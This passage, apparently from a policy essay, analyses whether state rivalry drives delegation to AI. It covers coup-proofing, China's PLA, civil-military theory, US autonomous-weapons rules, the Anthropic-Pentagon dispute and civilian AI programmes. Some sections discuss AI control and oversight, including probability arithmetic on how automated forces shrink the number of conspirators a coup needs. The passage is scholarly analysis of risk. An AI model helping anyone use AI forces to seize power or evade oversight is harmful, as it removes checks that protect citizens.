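Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, thinks this is the wrong structure because such commands normally operate forces rather than buy equipment. He would prefer an agency that develops drones and hands them to the services, and he warns against letting a distant headquarters run drone operations that depend on close work with the troops. He is probably right about operations, but his agency would have to hand its finished drones to services that might not want them.

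The most immediate test is funding. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, but put the request in a separate spending bill that may not pass. Senate appropriators included $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences in the regular bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Democrats are about to take control of both chambers of Congress, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the future of the funding and the defence policy bill uncertain.

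A large budget would show only that Congress supports drones. If the command has overcome the services' resistance, we would expect the services to start paying for autonomous systems out of their ordinary budgets and to give up some crewed aircraft or ships to do so. We would also expect the deputy secretary to sometimes rule against a service that wants to protect a crewed programme, and the command to cancel drones that fail. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the command's planners promised in October to use results from exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, but they gave no date for the first tests.

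Promotions will take longest to change. The closest precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1986 after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Congress gave it its own budget over the services' objections. A former head of that command became Army chief of staff in 2003, 17 years later. On the same timetable, an officer from the Autonomous Warfare Command would lead a service in the early 2040s.

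The command could pass all of these tests without delegating many more decisions to AI, because a drone that a soldier steers remotely counts towards its goals as much as one that picks its own targets.

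## Civilian control and rulers' fear of coups

In many countries the army could remove the ruler, and the ruler knows it. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes or armed forces removed 205 of them, and foreign intervention removed 16. A dictator who wants to stay in office therefore has good reason to watch his generals more closely than he watches neighbouring states.

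*Coup-proofing* is what rulers do to keep their own armed forces from overthrowing them, and it often makes those forces weaker in battle. A ruler who fears a coup may refuse AI that would help win wars, or want AI that is of little use against foreign enemies.

### What rulers give up to stay in power

James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, studied Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia in *Coup-Proofing* (1999). Rulers there gave the command positions that mattered most in a coup to relatives and members of groups they trusted. They also built a second armed force alongside the regular army. It only had to be able to hold off the few units that could reach the capital quickly, not defeat the whole army. Several security agencies spied on the army and on each other.

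Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, examines in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) how such measures affect fighting.

| Practice | How it protects the ruler | What it costs in war |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel forces | A loyal guard can fight rebel units near the capital | The two forces compete for weapons and coordinate badly |
| Promotion for loyalty | Commanders owe their careers to the ruler | Capable officers stay junior or leave |
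| Restricted training | Units that never exercise together can't easily march on the capital together | They can't easily attack an enemy together either |
| Centralized command | Officers can't move troops without permission | Units wait for orders while the battle changes |

Talmadge compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their 1980–88 war. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had survived a coup attempt and an air attack on his palace by early 1962. He promoted officers for loyalty and made many military decisions himself. At Ap Bac in January 1963, his troops outnumbered communist fighters by about four to one and had helicopters and armoured vehicles, but let them escape. He was right to fear his generals, who overthrew him and had him killed that November. North Vietnam's leaders had a united party and little reason to fear a coup, so they could promote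 good officers and train them hard. Their army fought better with less equipment.

Saddam Hussein controlled his army much as Diem had, and it performed poorly after he invaded Iran in 1980. Iran couldn't take full advantage because its new leaders had purged the shah's officers and built up the Revolutionary Guards as a rival force. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the sea. Saddam then allowed parts of his army to train realistically and gave capable officers more freedom. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook Faw in less than two days. After the war he sidelined some of the generals who had helped win it.

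Talmadge argues that rulers knowingly weaken their armies as long as they fear a coup more than a defeat. A comparison of four armies can't prove this, because a ruler's fear is hard to measure separately from what he does about it. But Iraq is a strong case, because the same ruler, Saddam, changed his methods when defeat became more likely. Military rivalry forced him to delegate more to his officers, but only after more than five years of war, and he took back some of that freedom when the danger had passed.

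### Machines that don't mutiny

How a ruler's fear of coups affects his use of AI depends on who would lose power to it. A ruler needs soldiers and police to stay in office, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limits what he can do. They can refuse particular orders, and if he antagonizes them too much, they can overthrow him or stand aside while others do. In January 2011 the Tunisian army did not rescue President Ben Ali from a popular uprising, and he fled after 23 years in power.

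Automated forces could remove these limits. Kulveit and colleagues list control as a reason for states to adopt AI, separate from competition with other states, because AI systems, "if successfully controlled", don't build up their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. The essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* describes how much effort it takes to get the same obedience from people. In East Germany, about one in a hundred citizens informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. AI agents might serve whoever controlled their training or instructions, without leaking secrets or refusing illegal orders.

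Medieval Egyptian sultans sought obedient soldiers by buying enslaved boys from abroad and training them as cavalry, partly because the boys had no local families to favour. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years. Even if military AI never tried to seize power itself, the people who control it might use it to do so.

Automating the armed forces can make a coup plot easier to keep secret, because fewer people may need to join it. Suppose a plotter needs ten commanders, and each has a 10% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If the forces are automated and two technicians can change the forces' instructions, the plotter needs only those two, and the chance rises to 81%. The ruler could lower it to 59% by requiring five officials from rival agencies to approve any change. That would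 copy the overlapping agencies Quinlivan describes, but it would also let each of the five block the ruler's own orders.

A foreign supplier can worry a ruler as much as a disloyal technician. In 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. A country that imports an AI command system gives its supplier a similar power to refuse. The supplier might also be able to see where the country's forces are, or disable them during a coup the supplier favours.

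A ruler has the most reason to welcome automated forces if he mainly fears that his soldiers won't fire on protesters, and if people he trusts can build and maintain the machines at home. He should be more reluctant if he mainly fears a plot by a small group, since automation reduces the number of people the plotters need. A poor dictatorship that imports its weapons may badly want such machines but still be unwise to buy them.

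AI could also reduce the harm that coup-proofing does to an army's ability to fight. Centralized armies fight badly because officers have to wait for orders. Software could act at once on instructions written in the capital, without giving any officer more freedom. A ruler might then let AI make decisions that he would never leave to a colonel. In Rendall's terms, competition at home and abroad would both favour delegating to AI, as both eventually favoured nationalism.

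No government has yet shown that this works in war. The software would depend on reports from officers who are afraid to send bad news, and it would need the large, realistic exercises that rulers who fear coups restrict. The machines might be good enough to suppress protests but not to defeat a capable army. Rulers would then adopt them for domestic reasons and gain little against rivals.

### The Party and the army in China

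China has one of the strongest systems of political control over an army. The People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party rather than the state, and Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Political commissars share authority with unit commanders, and Party committees discuss important decisions. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The Party had him imprisoned, and his troops went in under other commanders. His troops and other units killed at least several hundred people.

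Xi has also purged the PLA's leadership. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Of the commission's seven members in 2022, only Xi and one other had not been removed or put under investigation. The official charges against the nine officers included corruption, so the purges don't prove that Xi feared a coup. But the armed forces' newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority over the army.

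CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that the PLA has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. The PLA may want this partly because it doubts its own officers. For about a decade, Chinese military publications have complained of the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. But a 2025 *PLA Daily* article argued that AI should support human commanders and not replace them. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Sam Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts had serious doubts about whether military AI could be trusted.

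The effect of Party control on these choices can only be inferred. Chinese officers could hardly publish an article recommending AI because soldiers might disobey the Party, so the published arguments are mostly about fighting. The Party has a reason not to delegate, because a commissar and a committee can't discuss a decision that takes half a second, and giving it to software removes them from it as well as the commander. But the Party also has a reason to delegate, because software written under Beijing's supervision could let the leadership direct distant units without relying on officers it distrusts. Chinese companies can supply much of the technology, so Xi has less to fear from foreign suppliers than most rulers do.

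Xi will probably accept a good deal of automation in fast, local fighting and in monitoring his own forces. He will probably leave decisions about whole campaigns to people the Party chooses. This is compatible with his public demand that AI stay under human control, because he doesn't specify which humans. If so, how much China delegates to AI will depend partly on how far Xi trusts his officers, and the United States could mistake automation meant to control those officers for preparation for a faster war.

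### Civilian control in democracies

Democratic leaders seldom expect a coup, but they still need the armed forces to do what elected governments want. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) analyses this as a *principal–agent problem*, in which a principal gives work to an agent who knows more about the job and may want something different, as when a car owner relies on a mechanic. Elected leaders are the principals and officers are the agents. In Feaver's sense, even hard-working officers "shirk" if, for example, they delay an order they dislike or offer a president only the options they prefer. Whether they shirk depends on how far their views differ from the civilians', how closely the civilians watch them and whether they expect punishment.

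Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at the West Point military academy, argued in War on the Rocks in 2026 that the United States now has two alignment problems: keeping the armed forces loyal to the constitutional state and keeping AI systems aligned with human aims. According to Lebanon24, which summarized his article in Arabic, he considers this the greatest challenge to American civil–military relations since the nuclear bomb. He argues that both armies and AI systems can do society great harm and need some independence to do their jobs, and that outsiders have difficulty monitoring them and judge them largely by how they perform in training.

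The comparison is useful, but officers and AI systems respond to different kinds of control. Engineers can run the same software through thousands of simulated battles and record every decision, which no president can do with a general. But they can't threaten the software with dismissal or a court martial. If Feaver is right that officers obey partly because they expect punishment for shirking, a government that replaces them with AI has to rely more on monitoring and on how the system was built.

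Lipsky proposes that the Pentagon write constitutional rules, laws and military policies into the instructions of its AI systems. More ambitiously, officers and companies could develop a framework of behaviour together and use it to train military models. He compares the US Constitution with the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, and finds that the latter relies heavily on values and has fewer firm rules than the Constitution about who may decide what.

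Lipsky also thinks a human in the loop is not enough if that person can't understand the system or find its mistakes. Civilian leaders could also misuse military AI, whereas some soldiers in a human army might refuse their orders. He suggests an oversight body modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission and created a congressional committee to supervise it. He would limit how long the new body exists so that it doesn't develop permanent interests of its own.

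### The American rules in 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

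The 2023 version of the directive was apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating its definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days.

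Other policies have made testing harder. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, explain that the Pentagon's January strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't written into law. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the deadline and said AI must be reliable and controllable, but it didn't name an office or provide money to ensure this. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many old barriers needed to go, but they worry that officers will either distrust a model nobody has tested properly and stop using it, or trust it too much because its recommendations sound precise.

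Congress could make human responsibility harder to remove by writing it into law, but it hasn't done so for military AI in general. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills were still pending in the autumn. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to put limits on military AI into the annual defence policy act. That may be more promising than a separate bill, because Congress passes the act every year.

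### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a company may limit how the armed forces use its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Anthropic rejected Pete Hegseth's demand to remove them, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

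The Pentagon had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

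The appeals court's reasoning resembles a ruler's worry about a foreign supplier. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The majority still thought Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. The judges in the majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

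Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a similar reason on CNBC on 20 November. He said Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two exceptions at the centre of the dispute. He didn't cite foreign competition as a reason there, though in February he had told CBS News that the United States had to be prepared for what China was doing. Hegseth had also described military AI as a race in January. Officials therefore invoked rivalry to argue for fewer limits on AI, but they justified the designation mainly by arguing that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict the armed forces.

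Rivalry may still have made officials less tolerant of such restrictions. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that governments want both private companies' expertise and control over what the companies do with it, but can't fully have both. Rapid technological change makes governments more dependent on companies and encourages light rules, while strong geopolitical competition encourages governments to reassert control. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect strict rules backed by sanctions, which fairly describes how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. In their theory, though, rivalry tightens the state's control over companies, which doesn't imply that the state will hand its own decisions to AI.

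The Pentagon's choice also resembles the trade-off in Talmadge's cases. Its forces had relied on Claude in the war with Iran, even after talks with Anthropic collapsed, yet it chose to lose the model rather than accept a supplier's limits. It could do so because on 1 May it cleared more companies to provide leading AI models on its most secret networks, raising the number from one to eight. If competition with China had made Claude indispensable, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to give up.

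## Whether rivalry reaches civilian administration

Most government decisions are civilian, such as assessing taxes, paying pensions, licensing restaurants and hearing lawsuits. Foreign armies don't attack a country because this work is slow, so rivalry can put pressure on civilian offices only indirectly. For that to happen, better administration must bring in more revenue, support more industry or help the state mobilize people for war. The government must then turn those gains into military power, and that power must make the country safer.

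### How much of an office's gain reaches the battlefield

Tax offices affect military power more directly than most civilian offices do, because they raise the money that funds armies. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that Americans paid about $4 trillion in tax for 2022, but only about $90 billion of it was paid late or because the agency pursued it. If AI helped the agency increase that $90 billion by 20%, the extra $18 billion would raise total revenue by about 0.45%. If Congress gave the armed forces their usual share, the military budget would also rise by about 0.45%.

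Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, provide a rough way to estimate the last step. They compared the tax revenues of the two sides in European battles between 1500 and 1800. Their main estimate implies that each extra 1% of revenue added about 0.17 percentage points to the richer side's chance of winning. At that rate, a 20% improvement in tax enforcement would raise the chance of winning a battle by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Modern wars are different, but their outcomes would have to depend far more on money for this gain to matter.

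The gain is larger for states that collect taxes poorly. If AI raised a weak state's total revenue by 20%, it would gain about three more percentage points by the same estimate. Gains in industry could also add up over time. If faster permits raised economic growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, the economy would be about 4% larger after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, but few governments plan that far ahead.

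Some of the extra revenue may never reach the army, since a parliament can spend it on pensions or cut taxes instead. Even if it does, it may not help the state survive, since Fazal found that a state's resources had little to do with whether it survived. Any pressure from rivalry would also favor good administration, which isn't the same as delegating decisions to AI. For example, software can pick out suspicious tax returns while an official still decides what each taxpayer owes.

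### When war built the tax office

The best-known argument that war shapes civilian government comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in 1975 that "War made the state and the state made war". Rulers who wanted bigger armies needed more tax revenue, and to collect it they needed officials who could measure land and trade. They often had to grant taxpayers rights in return. The historian John Brewer found that Britain had about 1,200 excise officials in 1690 and about 4,900 in 1783, after nearly a century of repeated wars with France.

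In *Bringing War Back In*, Schenoni thinks no other explanation of how states formed comes close to this one. He quotes Tilly's count of more or less independent political units in Europe, which fell from about 500 in 1500 to about 25 in 1900, or by an average of about 0.75% a year. That is faster than the rate of violent state death between 1816 and 1945. But many of the 500 disappeared through marriage, inheritance or union, so the fall doesn't measure how often war destroyed badly run states.

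Gennaioli and Voth point out that Europeans fought constantly before 1600 too, mostly without building strong states. They think war later led to stronger states because it had become more expensive. Cannon made old walls useless, new fortresses were extremely expensive, and rulers began to pay permanent armies.

In one model, two rulers decide whether to spend money on centralizing tax collection, knowing that the winner of a war will take some of the loser's revenue. If money has little effect on who wins, a ruler who builds a good tax system mainly gives the enemy more to take, so the threat of war discourages state-building. If money largely decides who wins, a ruler has good reason to build a better tax system. But a ruler whose nobles and provinces resist strongly may find it too expensive to keep up with the rival, and stop trying. War then strengthens states that are internally united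 and leaves divided ones further behind.

The history fits this model fairly well. Between 1500 and 1780, English tax per person rose from 1.5 to 15.5 times the daily urban wage, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. Among divided states, the chance that this measure fell from one fifty-year period to the next was 12.5% before 1650 and 33% afterwards. Richer powers won less than half of their battles before 1650, but afterwards they won more often than they lost.

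The evidence that money became more important is weaker than it looks. Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 battles, but their regression for the years before 1650 uses only 38. The estimated effect of money is larger after 1650, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. Gennaioli and Voth say they are testing whether the correlations fit their theory, not proving that war caused the change.

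If they are right, rivalry should put the most pressure on civilian offices when wars are expensive and governments have little money to spare. Early modern states regularly spent 80% or more of their budgets on war. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the world average in 2024 was about 7%. A government that spends 7% on its armed forces could double that by cutting everything else by about 7.5%. This would be politically painful, but no office would have to become more efficient. Modern states therefore have a reserve that early modern rulers lacked, and a threatened government can draw on it long before it has to automate civilian work such as tax collection.

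### Why defeat didn't remove Paraguay

War would select for good administration if well-run states usually won and badly run ones disappeared. Paraguay is a counterexample. According to Schenoni, in the early 1860s it had better security forces and public schools than its neighbours, and a more capable state. It then fought Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870, nearly forced them to surrender, and lost. Yet Paraguay survived what was probably the world's deadliest war between states from 1815 to 1914.

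Paraguay's state became much weaker than Argentina's, but mostly in the decades after the war. Schenoni explains this through domestic politics. Preparing for war strengthens a state, but only temporarily. Victory makes the politicians and officials who ran the war popular, so they can keep building the state, while defeat discredits them and passes power to people who already opposed a strong state.

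Latin America is a good place to test this because defeated states there usually survived, and researchers can follow them. In Europe many losers disappeared, so historians mostly compare winners. Schenoni analyses data for the whole region from 1865 to 1913 and finds that a gap in capacity opened between winners and losers after their wars and then grew. Chile, Costa Rica and Uruguay won and built strong states, while Bolivia, Paraguay and Peru lost and declined.

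Other scholars of the region think war mattered much less, and attribute strong states to trade, city elites or export booms. Schenoni replies that victory often made the booms possible. Chile, for example, captured its nitrate fields in a war. This reply weakens his own explanation, because defeat deprived Peru of nitrate income as well as discrediting its politicians, and the lost income could explain much of its decline. He accepts that Germany and Japan rebuilt strong states after their defeat in 1945, and attributes this to the Cold War, which put them on the front line of a new conflict.

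Schenoni disagrees with Gennaioli and Voth less than it seems. Even after a large increase in its revenue advantage, the richer side's chance of winning a battle rose only from 54.5% to 62.8%, so a capable state could still easily lose. The outcome of a war is therefore unreliable evidence of how well a government runs its offices. If Schenoni is right, the outcome also changes those offices, largely regardless of their quality. A government that won a war soon after automating its ministries would probably keep the new systems even if they hadn't helped, and a defeated one might abandon good systems because voters associated them with failure.

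### What four governments have handed over

Recent programmes show which civilian decisions governments are willing to give to AI, and what reasons they give.

| Programme | What AI does | What people still decide | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Medicare reviews, from 2026 | Helps assess requests for certain treatments | Every refusal | Waste and fraud |
| China: Futian district, Shenzhen, from 2025 | Checks documents and sorts residents' requests | Official decisions, with a named person responsible for each program | Efficiency |
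| United Arab Emirates: federal agents, from 2026 | Checks tax data and supports purchasing, customer service and IT | Services the government considers too risky for AI | Cost, speed and being first |
| Albania: Diella, from 2025 | Helps people use a government website | Who wins public contracts | Corruption |

The American programme operates in six states and covers some patients in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Private companies use AI to review whether treatments that doctors often overuse are necessary, and they earn a share of the money saved. Only a licensed clinician can decide to refuse a treatment. This requirement protects patients only if the clinician has time to disagree with the software and no reason to favour the company.

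American officials have also relied on AI to decide what to cut. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used an AI program to flag contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs as unnecessary. The program read only the beginning of each document and valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. The department said its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything. The administration's AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*, but its passage on government offices is about serving the public more efficiently.

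In February 2025, Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. The district said they cut the time needed to review documents by 90%. Under national guidelines issued that October, government departments were to use such models as assistants. China's highest court had already ruled out letting AI decide cases in place of judges.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious target. It plans to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology. In November 2026 the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform for the agents, according to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to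 Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026).

The UAE aims for agentic AI to power half of government operations, but its first agents have narrower tasks. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that helps check tax data and another that gives customer service staff information faster. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company executive, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. He expects fully autonomous decisions in complex areas to remain limited.

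The UAE has also excluded some services. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the government could tolerate some use of AI in about 70% of services, but that the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. He said every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for people and other AI systems to audit, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

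Albania made the boldest promise but has delegated the least. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to the Greek news site Reporter. A year later its role in tenders was unclear, and the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development. Meanwhile, in a case about rigged tenders, prosecutors had charged the director of the agency that built Diella, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prosecutors have no evidence that anyone used Diella to rig the tenders.

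Rama now promises less. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official account of his new procurement model, says that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. He has also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

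None of the four governments gives a military rival as its main reason for these programmes. Stated reasons are usually poor evidence of real ones, but the omission is informative in the American case, because US officials readily mention China when they argue for military AI. Albania does face pressure from abroad, because corruption stands in the way of its joining the European Union, but this is pressure to meet membership requirements rather than to beat a rival.

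The UAE comes closest to competing. A cabinet minister called its AI agent project "national, sovereign, and strategic" in The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*, and its prime minister wants it to be a model for the world. This fits Rendall's idea that states compete for influence, which includes being copied by other states. But wanting to be first isn't a response to a rival's success, and a neighbour that ignored the UAE's example would risk little more than seeming outdated.

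### Saving money without a rival

Kulveit and colleagues list administrative efficiency as a separate reason for states to adopt AI, and it explains these programmes better than rivalry does. They argue that AI can analyse data continuously, put new rules into effect almost immediately and apply them more consistently than people do. It may also cost less than officials in the long run.

If rivalry is the main cause, threatened states should automate first, starting with the offices their armies depend on. If governments mainly want to save money, they should start with large numbers of similar cases where mistakes do little harm, whether or not they have dangerous neighbours. Document checks and customer service fit the cost-saving explanation, as does the UAE's choice of services based on how much harm a mistake could do. Albania belongs to NATO and has no obvious military reason to automate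 its tenders. But four well-known programmes are too few to settle the question, and tax audits and procurement would be early candidates under either explanation.

The pressure to be efficient is weak in one respect, because a wasteful licensing office won't go bankrupt or lose customers to a competitor. Its staff, and perhaps their union, will also resist job cuts. But the pressure returns with every annual budget, whereas a war may not come for decades. Countries with ageing populations and large debts will face it even if they have no enemies.

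A treaty between rivals could reduce the pressure to automate government offices if governments were doing so because they feared each other. A government that automates to save money would continue despite the treaty. For example, the understanding on military AI that Bessent said Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 gives neither country a reason to stop replacing pension clerks with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also use Tilly's work to argue that citizens could lose their means of objecting. States educated people and gave them rights partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI came to produce most of a country's taxable income, its government could be in a similar position. AI would first have to take over a large part of the economy, so citizens' loss of influence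 can't explain today's programmes, but it could make later ones harder to reverse.

### Offices close to the war

Civilian offices differ in how soon their failures harm an army. If a procurement office is slow, soldiers may run out of ammunition within weeks. Logistics and border control affect the fighting similarly, and so does tax collection during a long war. A slow welfare office, court or licensing authority can cause great hardship, but it seldom affects a battle. Governments also have more reason to keep people in charge of these offices, because someone who loses a benefit or a lawsuit is entitled to an explanation and an appeal.

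Ukraine is the strongest test of whether war forces civilian offices to delegate to AI. The work of these offices affects the army unusually directly, because the government spends its own tax revenue mainly on defence and depends on foreign aid for much of its civilian spending. But the aid also relieves some of the pressure to tax well. Schenoni cites the political scientist Didac Queralt, who argues that many nineteenth-century states borrowed abroad to pay for wars and so never built strong tax systems.

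Ukraine's government launched its main digital service, an app called Diia, in February 2020 to make government services more convenient and reduce corruption. The full-scale invasion two years later led to its rapid expansion. Ukrainians used Diia to claim relief payments, report damage to their homes and buy war bonds, and a related chatbot let them report Russian troops. In September 2025 the government added an AI assistant, whose first service was to issue certificates of income. This saves time but involves almost no judgement, since the assistant only retrieves information already in state records.

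Ukraine's procurement at first moved away from automation. The government had bought most goods through an open electronic auction system, but days after the invasion it let officials sign contracts directly because auctions were too slow. It restored most of the competitive rules that October. In January 2023 journalists revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay inflated prices for soldiers' food. In this case, the government gave officials more discretion so that they could buy quickly, and corruption was a reason to withdraw it.

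Ukraine later automated part of the supply of drones. Units upload videos of their strikes, receive points for confirmed hits and spend the points on new equipment through an online market. A formula now partly determines which units get more drones, which officers in Kyiv used to decide. By late 2025 the defence ministry was also automatically extending many men's deferments from conscription when state registers showed that they still qualified. The others had to apply.

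These decisions are important, and war clearly hastened their automation, but the software that makes them applies fixed rules that people wrote and can read. It doesn't use AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that states weakened by long wars may replace officials with AI. Ukraine had strong reasons to do so by the end of 2025, after almost four years of full-scale war had drawn many of its working-age men into the army. But it had handed only routine decisions to simple software and left most of the difficult ones to people.
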